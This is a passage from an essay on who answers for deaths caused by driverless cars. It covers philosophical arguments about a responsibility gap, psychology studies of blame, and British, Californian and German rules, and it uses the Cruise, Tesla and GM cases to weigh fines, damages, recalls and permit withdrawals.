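Extra traffic is a more realistic threat. Zipper argues that people will travel more if robotaxis are pleasant to use. Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, and about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without a passenger. If someone replaces a mile in their own car with a robotaxi trip, the robotaxi may drive two miles to provide it. A robotaxi 50% safer per mile would then save no lives, while one 80% safer would still cut the risk by 60%. Human-driven taxis also drive empty between passengers, so replacing them would bring a larger benefit.

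### The responsibility gap

Even if driverless cars save many lives, the claim about justice remains. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can do that, but a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen. If such a machine kills someone, there is a *responsibility gap* because no person can fairly be blamed.

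Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers didn't intend the attack and may have warned that the aircraft could choose the wrong target. The officer who sent it didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because somebody must be able to answer for deaths in war.

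He took a different view of cars, arguing with Mark Howard in 2017 that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars are safer than human drivers. There could be good reason to treat war and driving differently, since soldiers kill deliberately and need someone to justify each target, whereas a car company is trying to avoid killing anyone.

When someone causes harm, people usually want that person to suffer for it, and many philosophers think they are right. John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) argued that as robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish, but the robot can't deserve punishment and the people who made it may not deserve it either. Danaher called this a *retribution gap*. He worried that people might then choose a scapegoat or lose trust in the law, but he also saw an opportunity for those who want the law to rely less on retribution.

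The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed three ways to apply criminal law to a machine, which *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) summarises. A court could treat the machine as the tool of a person who used it to commit a crime. It could convict a maker or user who should have foreseen the crime as a natural result of their actions. Or it could convict the machine itself, if the machine were independent and intelligent enough to count as a moral agent. The first approach would cover deliberate killings, but hardly any road deaths are deliberate. Convicting the car would give a victim's family a named culprit, but the car could not understand what it had done.

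### Sharing responsibility among users

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin (2015) worried that making manufacturers pay for every crash might discourage them from building cars that save lives. They rejected requiring passengers in fully driverless cars to watch the road and intervene, because people are bad at this and the duty would exclude blind people and others who could benefit most.

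They suggested that all users should share responsibility instead. Everyone who rides in a driverless car exposes other people to the same small risk. If one car kills a pedestrian, its passenger was unlucky but did nothing worse than the passengers whose cars arrived safely. Users could therefore pay for the harm together through a tax or compulsory insurance.

This avoids the moral luck that separated the two drivers at one red light, and it gives victims reliable compensation. But it does not satisfy the wish to punish, and passengers have no control over how well the software drives. If users paid all the compensation, manufacturers would have less reason to make their cars safer, unless the insurer charged more for dangerous models or recovered its money from the manufacturer.

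### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

Critics of the responsibility gap reply that a company doesn't need to foresee a particular crash to be responsible for the risk. If its cars are in 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, it can expect about 11 in a billion miles, so it knows that people will probably die even though it can't know who. It also chooses how much to test, which roads to use and when to release an update. Managers who ignored a known fault would be to blame in a familiar way, even though the software made the final error.

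A company can be answerable for a death without deserving punishment. It might take every reasonable precaution and still kill someone, in which case there is no wrongdoer, as with Williams's lorry driver. There is already no one to prosecute for many deaths involving human drivers.

If driverless cars replaced all human driving in Italy and halved road deaths from the 2025 total of 2,868, about 1,434 fewer people would die each year, and the 1,062 road homicide cases would disappear. Someone who rejected the cars so that drivers could still be punished would be accepting about 1.35 extra deaths for each case.

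Retribution, the belief that wrongdoers deserve punishment, gives no reason to want more wrongdoing. If a drunk person doesn't drive because a machine is driving, no guilty person escapes justice. Retribution does give a strong reason to object when people at a company have done wrong and nobody can identify them, or the law protects them.

A lower total could also be unjust if the risk shifted from drunk drivers to people who had taken no risks, for instance if robotaxis protected their passengers well but hit more pedestrians. Waymo's figures, though, show larger reductions in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists than in injury crashes overall. The new victims would still be different people from the old ones, and a family whose child died because of a software fault will not find much comfort in the lower total.

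### Whom people blame

Psychologists have tested these reactions by describing crashes to volunteers and changing only who was driving. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed both human drivers and automated cars less when the situation was difficult, but blamed the automated car more than a human in the same situation, even when it might be harder for a machine. Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020) also found that people blamed an artificial driver more than a human one for a crash.

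Drivers who share control with a machine can get the opposite treatment. Awad and colleagues (2020) described cars in which a human and a machine could each have prevented a pedestrian's death. When only one made a mistake, people mainly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. That fits the American prosecutions of people who were supervising partly automated cars, but it gives a robotaxi company no reason to expect less blame, because its passengers don't share the driving.

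In two studies with 3,559 participants, Lima and colleagues (2021) found that people wanted to punish automated agents, although they didn't think the agents had minds and didn't expect punishment to deter or to bring retribution. This is good evidence for the psychological part of Danaher's argument, that people still want to punish when a machine is at fault. The philosophical part is less secure, because a wish for punishment that people don't expect to work is a weak reason to keep human drivers on the road.

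All these experiments used short, imaginary stories. Jurors, who hear weeks of evidence, and bereaved families might react differently. People may also blame driverless cars less as they get used to them.

### Apology, explanation and compensation

Some of what a bereaved family needs can come only from a person. A driver who has killed someone may feel agent-regret and tell the family so. A company can't feel anything, and a spokesperson who says "we are sorry" may never have worked on the car. An engineer or manager who made a relevant decision could meet the family and accept responsibility for it. That would be closer to a driver's apology, but the company's lawyers might well forbid it.

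The wording matters too. Jennifer Robbennolt (2003) asked people to imagine being injured by a cyclist who then offered to settle the claim. Without an apology, 52% were inclined to accept the offer, compared with 73% when the cyclist accepted responsibility and 35% when the cyclist only expressed sympathy. The injuries were imaginary and far less serious than a death, but the result suggests a robotaxi company that expresses sympathy without accepting responsibility could do more harm than by saying nothing.

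Families may get a better explanation of a crash if the car was driverless. The car's sensors record its surroundings and actions, whereas a driver may remember little or have reason to lie. But this helps only if the company shares the records honestly. In 2023 a driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet. California regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about what happened, according to Zipper. Tesla redacts the description of events from the crash reports it sends to NHTSA, according to Understanding AI.

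Charles Vincent and colleagues (1994) surveyed patients and relatives who were suing over medical injuries and found that they wanted honesty, recognition of what they had suffered and an assurance that others would learn from the injury. A driverless car company is well placed to give that last assurance because it can correct a fault in every car it runs, while a remorseful driver can promise only to drive more carefully.

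Compensation could also be quicker if the company or its insurer paid without making the family prove fault. In the Cruise case, the injured woman received a settlement of roughly $10 million. Money can pay for care and replace lost earnings, but it may look like a fee for killing someone if it comes without an admission of what went wrong.

An empty driver's seat also means nobody is there to help straight away. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stopped with its wheel on top of it. The car stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. A human driver could have heard him and moved the car, whether or not they feared prison.

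## Making companies answer for driverless vehicles

The threat of prison has little effect on most drivers, partly because each can reasonably expect never to kill anyone. A company with a large driverless fleet can't expect that, because even a fleet 80% safer than human drivers would be in about one fatal crash over the distance Waymo now covers in a year.

### Why a company should be easier to deter

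Becker's model of the calculating offender fits a company better than it fits a person. A company has lawyers who know the penalties and analysts who can estimate how often its cars will crash. It also makes its main safety decisions months before a collision, not in the last second. Its cars record every crash, so engineers can see which mistakes recur and correct them across the fleet with one software update.

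On this reasoning, a company will correct a fault if

p × D × n > c

where n is the number of deaths the correction would prevent each year, D is what the company pays for a death when it has to pay, p is the chance that it has to pay, and c is the yearly cost of the correction. If the correction would prevent two deaths a year at $10 million each, it is worth up to $20 million to a company that always pays. If the company pays in only one case out of three, it is worth less than $7 million. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that courts should therefore multiply damages by 1/p, so that a company that pays one time in three pays three times the harm.

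The same calculation can also discourage safety improvements. In the 1970s Ford gave regulators an analysis of an $11 part that would reduce fires when vehicles rolled over. Ford estimated that fitting the part to 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million and bring just under $50 million in benefits, valuing each death at $200,000. The analysis covered the whole industry's vehicles and a different kind of crash from the one at issue with the Ford Pinto, although people often cite it as Ford's reason for not fixing that car's fuel tank. Still, a company that thinks only about money will leave a fault unfixed whenever the deaths cost it less than the repair.

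### Why it may not respond

Penalties are often very small relative to a large company's revenue. Tesla's revenue in 2025 was about $95 billion, or $260 million a day. That year, NHTSA could fine a carmaker at most about $139 million for a related series of violations, which is roughly half a day's revenue for Tesla. Shareholders bear such a fine, while a manager who launched a car too early may have already left the company with a bonus.

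It can also be hard to say who made the decision that led to a death, because a fatal error may depend on the choice of sensors, the test plan and the launch date, which different people approved in different years. A British court can convict a company of corporate manslaughter only if the way senior managers ran it was a substantial part of a gross failure of care. Proving this is much harder than proving that a driver was using a phone.

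The company also holds most of the evidence. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it didn't have key data from a fatal Autopilot crash, but an expert working for the victims then recovered the data from the car's computer. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* describes another Florida case, in which a family alleged that Tesla had withheld records of crash tests and asked the court to rule against the company as a punishment. Without such records, a family can't easily show what a company knew. If companies can hide faults, p in the formula falls and so does the deterrent.

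Even a willing company may not fix a fault at the first attempt. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district kept reporting violations after a software update meant to fix the fault.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* to decide in advance who is responsible for a self-driving car. The transport minister may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally, in stated places and conditions, with nobody watching the road. The safety principles used in that decision must be designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets.

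Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which will usually be a company. It has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to standard, and it must be competent, reputable and financially sound. If nobody in the car can take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with any problems.

Some authorised cars will still have a person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, that person is not criminally liable for how it drives. The immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so within a set period. It also doesn't cover someone who tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't. Unlike Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe, a user-in-charge would have no duty to watch the road.

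If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the minister can order the company to change it, compensate people or pay a fine. Regulations may link the maximum fine to turnover, which would partly answer the objection that fines are too small. A single such infraction is also legally enough to suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation.

If a driverless car ran the red light that the two English drivers ran, the minister would have the same powers whether it crossed an empty road or killed a pedestrian. The Act's treatment of the driving itself is therefore largely free of moral luck. The Act doesn't create a crime of causing death by bad automated driving, though a company could still face a corporate manslaughter charge after a death.

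Its main new crimes for companies concern information:

| Offence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| Failing to answer an official demand for information, or answering it misleadingly | 2 years |
| Giving false safety information or withholding it | 5 years |
| The same, if it concealed a heightened risk that then led to a death or serious injury | 14 years |
| Using a driverless vehicle without authorisation or licensed oversight, and causing a death | Life |

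Withholding safety information is a conduct offence, and a result offence built on it carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. The heaviest penalty therefore applies to a deliberate decision that people make at a desk, where deterrence is most likely to work. A company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions.

A company can't go to prison, so the Act also covers individuals. Regulations may require the company to nominate someone, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits an information offence, the nominated person also commits it unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who agreed to the offence or connived in it commits it too. Naming someone in advance reduces the problem of decisions being spread across many people, but a company might nominate a middle manager with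 little power over engineers. That person could then take the blame for other people's choices, as Elish described.

The Act also makes it easier for employees to talk. Officials can require a company to make employees available for interview, but prosecutors generally can't use their answers against them in a criminal trial unless the charge is lying or withholding information. Another part of the Act provides for inspectors who, like aviation investigators, look for the causes of crashes without assigning blame.

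Singh and Singh describe a 2018 law that handles compensation separately. The insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. Victims therefore don't have to prove a software fault, and the manufacturer still has a reason to prevent one.

Most of this is untested. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that rules for automated taxi and bus permits took effect on 15 May 2026, and that applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later. The law firm expected the first passenger services by the end of the year. Restrictions on calling a car "self-driving" when it isn't authorised begin on 7 January 2027.

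The minister can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until the safety principles take effect, and the government's consultation on a draft was open until 9 September 2026. In an earlier call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the government asked how sanctions and crash investigations should work, but it had not responded to the submissions by late July. CMS, another law firm, expected the Act to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027.

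### California's notices of noncompliance

Since July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car run a red light has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, as there is no driver to ticket. The California DMV, the state's licensing agency, explains the procedure in *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer leaves the notice in the car, hands it to a company representative or sends it to the company. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving could have injured someone.

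The notice carries no set fine. According to The Washington Times (2026), the DMV investigates, decides what the company must fix, and can restrict or withdraw its permit if it doesn't. This makes sense for a fleet, because ten notices for the same mistake point to one software fault, and fixing that fault does more good than ten small fines.

This system is weak because the company has to report itself. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out that police needn't send the DMV a copy of the notice, and that it is unclear how police could check that the company had sent one. A company that hid a notice would risk the severe penalty of losing its permit only if someone discovered what it had done.

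The DMV also gained milder penalties in April 2026. Before that, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it had done to just two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. It can now limit a company's fleet size, hours or area, or keep its cars off certain kinds of road, as it did when it ordered Waymo off the freeways that November. A regulator is more likely to use a penalty that doesn't shut down the whole service, so the change should make punishment more certain.

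Other new rules deal with stranded cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes on 1,593 occasions. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds and report each time a car gets stuck in traffic and needs a person to move it.

### Germany's technical supervisor

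Since 2021 German law has allowed driverless cars on approved routes if a *technical supervisor* is available. The supervisor is a person, not a company, and works from outside the car. If a lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car stops safely and proposes the manoeuvre. The supervisor then uses the car's data to decide whether to approve it. The supervisor must also be able to switch the car off.

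A supervisor responds to requests and alerts and doesn't have to watch the road for hours, which was the worst feature of Vasquez's job. The manufacturer must show that the car can reach a safe stop by itself. The car's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must maintain the car and make sure someone is supervising it. The keeper must also pay for deaths and injuries, up to €10 million per crash, even if no one proves it was at fault.

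German criminal law applies only to people, so a company can receive an administrative fine but not a conviction. If a supervisor carelessly approves a manoeuvre that kills someone, prosecutors could charge the supervisor with negligent killing, but it would be harder to prosecute the engineers who designed the approval-request screen. Driverless services in Germany are still too small to show whether this arrangement makes companies more careful.

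### Cruise

Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, has so far faced more kinds of penalty for a driverless crash than any other company. In August 2023 California let it run paid rides in San Francisco at all hours. Within days its cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles didn't want to close the service, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

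On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing against a red light near Market and Fifth streets, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, according to Local News Matters (2024). The car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, they tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems stopped that part from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. The company sent NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the written account, even in a further report ten days after the crash.

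California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It judged the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting the crash at a meeting by pausing the video before it showed the dragging. Cruise disputed that account of the meeting. The company soon stopped driverless trips nationwide.

| Time since the crash | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 22 days | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
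| 5 weeks | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision |
| 7 weeks | The chief executive resigns |
| 10 weeks | Cruise dismisses nine executives and cuts about a quarter of its staff |
| 8 months | California's utilities commission fines it $112,500 |
| 12 months | NHTSA fines it $1.5 million |
| 13 months | It agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |
| 14 months | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi service |

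Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had offered the state commission $75,000 when the fine could have reached $1.5 million. The NHTSA fine was for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. The three fines add up to about $2.1 million. General Motors took in that much every six minutes in 2024. The injured woman's settlement was roughly $10 million, nearly five times the total of the fines.

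The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise kept to its terms for three years. Cruise had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors charged no employee, but noted that the people Cruise had identified as responsible no longer worked there.

The suspension took Cruise's cars off the road, and the recall dealt with the fault that had made one of them drag the woman. The fines came after both, when Cruise had also replaced its leaders. Cruise never got back its permit to run cars without a driver. Any effect the fines had was on other companies, and nobody seems to have measured whether those companies now report crashes more honestly.

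General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, blamed the end of the service on the cost and growing competition, so the suspension doesn't fully explain it. A profitable service might have survived the same punishment.

### Suing the manufacturer

George McGee was driving his Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and began looking for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides died and Angulo was badly hurt. McGee paid a $1,000 fine and settled with the families. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026), and went to trial.

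In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the company 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, as CBT News reports. The total of about $243 million is slightly less than Tesla's average daily revenue. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it.

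Tesla appealed, and business groups and three state attorneys general filed briefs on its side in July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punitive damages make no sense when the jury mainly blamed the driver. The attorneys general say that large awards discourage useful inventions and that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Electrek. That cap would cut the $200 million punitive award to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also backs Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

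Even though McGee shares the blame, Tesla could have made a reckless choice of its own by letting people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, the size of the award should depend on how often Tesla escapes paying. Tesla owes 5.7 times its share of the compensation, which would be right if it paid in about one in six comparable cases. Nobody knows the real proportion, and juries don't set punitive damages this way.

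Most injury cases never reach a verdict. In June 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a pedestrian's death in a 2023 Arizona crash involving its Full Self-Driving system (Chen, 2026, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Pedestrian Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*). A settlement gives a family money without years of appeals, but no jury decides whether the software was at fault, and the company doesn't have to change the software.

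In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating that crash and others in poor visibility. In March 2026 it escalated the inquiry, which by then covered nine crashes in which the system had been slow to alert drivers in fog and similar conditions, according to Newsday. The escalation can lead to a recall, but it came more than two years after the death.

### The Cybercab

American carmakers certify their own cars. NHTSA sets the standards and checks later whether a car meets them, so a company can sell or run a car before the government has approved it. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)).

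NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla decided for itself that federal standards such as the one requiring a foot control for the brakes didn't apply to the Cybercab, because it has no driver. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had asked for federal permission for its own car and received it in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). If Tesla faces no serious penalty, other companies will have less reason to ask for permission first.

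NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions to answer under oath. Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October but marked the whole file confidential, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). NHTSA can still read the answers and act on them, but engineers, reporters and injured people can't check them. The investigation concerns compliance with federal safety standards, and a breach wouldn't by itself show that the Cybercab crashes more often. The government is rewriting several of these standards to suit driverless cars, so Tesla may be betting that they will change before NHTSA can enforce them.

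### Does liability prevent deaths?

The best-known test of how financial liability affects road deaths concerns drivers, not companies. In the 1970s about 16 American states adopted no-fault insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only in serious cases. Careless drivers therefore had less to pay. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared states between 1970 and 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws raised road deaths by about 6%.

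If that is right, the threat of paying damages saves many lives even though insurers pay most of them. But David Loughran (2001), at the research institute RAND, found that no-fault insurance had no significant effect on fatal crashes. Insurers can still charge careless drivers more under no-fault, which might explain why their driving hardly changed. A company that pays for its own crashes should respond more strongly to the threat of damages than an insured driver does, but neither study tested that.

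Evidence about manufacturers is less encouraging. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reviewed research on cars, small aircraft and a vaccine and found little sign that lawsuits had made them safer. They argued that regulation and the fear of losing customers already gave makers of widely sold products strong reasons to take care. Robotaxi companies also risk losing customers, but that risk may do less to protect pedestrians than passengers.

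Ford announced the Pinto recall in June 1978, before it was prosecuted, so the prosecution can't have caused the recall. The announcement followed a federal investigation, bad publicity and a $125 million punitive award that a judge later cut to $3.5 million. That August, three teenagers died in Indiana when a van hit their Pinto from behind and the car caught fire. The state charged Ford with reckless homicide, which carried a maximum fine of $30,000, and a jury acquitted the company in 1980.

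Some General Motors employees knew of problems with an ignition switch for about a decade before the company's first recall in February 2014. The faulty switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a better switch without changing the part number, which made the fault harder for others to trace. A compensation fund accepted 124 death claims. In 2015 the company paid $900 million, about 0.6% of that year's revenue, under a deferred prosecution agreement for concealing the defect, and prosecutors charged no individuals.

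Carmakers had already become much quicker to recall cars before that agreement. They recalled about 64 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, roughly three times as many as in 2013. Congressional hearings, the criminal investigation and fear of being next probably all contributed, as did a separate scandal over Takata airbags. The rise suggests that exposure can change an industry's behaviour well before a court imposes a penalty.

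Wider research on corporate crime has produced similar findings. Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled 58 studies and found little evidence that laws or punishments alone deterred companies. Regular inspections worked better, especially when combined with other measures. In a stronger test, David Levine and colleagues (2012) studied California workplaces the state had randomly chosen for safety inspections. The chosen workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards than similar ones that had not been chosen.

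Publicity can increase the effect of each inspection. Matthew Johnson (2020) estimated that one press release about a serious workplace violation improved safety at nearby firms as much as 210 inspections would. These studies covered factories and building sites, so the figures may not apply to robotaxis. But they suggest that frequent checks and public findings would improve safety more than a rare large fine. Tesla's answers about the Cybercab are confidential, which prevents that kind of publicity.

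### Comparing the penalties

| Penalty | Certainty | Speed | Power to fix the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison for executives | Very low; no charges at Cruise or over the GM switch | Years | Indirect, mainly by discouraging concealment |
| Company fines | Fairly high once a regulator proves a breach | 8 to 13 months for Cruise | Low, unless the fine comes with conditions |
| Civil damages | Depends on victims suing and getting the data | Over six years to the Benavides verdict | Indirect; a settlement may change nothing |
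| Recalls | High if the company admits the fault | 5 weeks for Cruise; much longer if disputed | High, if the correction works |
| Losing a permit | Low until recently in California | 22 days for Cruise | Stops the danger but doesn't repair the car |

Recalls address the cause of a crash most directly. In 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign in California because a small rounding error had shut down its driving system. The company corrected the code and needed to recall only three cars. California had also suspended Pony.ai's permit, which gave the company a strong reason to find the error quickly.

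A regulator's threat to withdraw a permit can change a company's behaviour even if it is never carried out. In December 2025 California threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars there over its use of the name Autopilot, and Tesla had changed its marketing by February. The Benavides case had by then gone on for years without producing that change.

Prison for executives is the hardest penalty to pass on to shareholders, so it may be worth reserving for people who hide a known danger. Prison is a poor way to punish honest engineering mistakes, because engineers who fear it may not write down their doubts.

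Withdrawing a permit can also lead to more deaths if the cars are safer than the drivers who replace them. At the rates Waymo reports, human drivers would have about 310 more injury crashes than Waymo over 100 million miles, roughly six months of its service. If passengers went back to their own cars and covered only half that distance, without the empty miles robotaxis drive between trips, the difference would be about 120. A regulator that believes these figures will hesitate to take the whole fleet off the road over one fault, and the company knows this. Banning the cars only from the roads where the fault is dangerous leads to fewer deaths, and the company is more likely to believe the regulator would do it.
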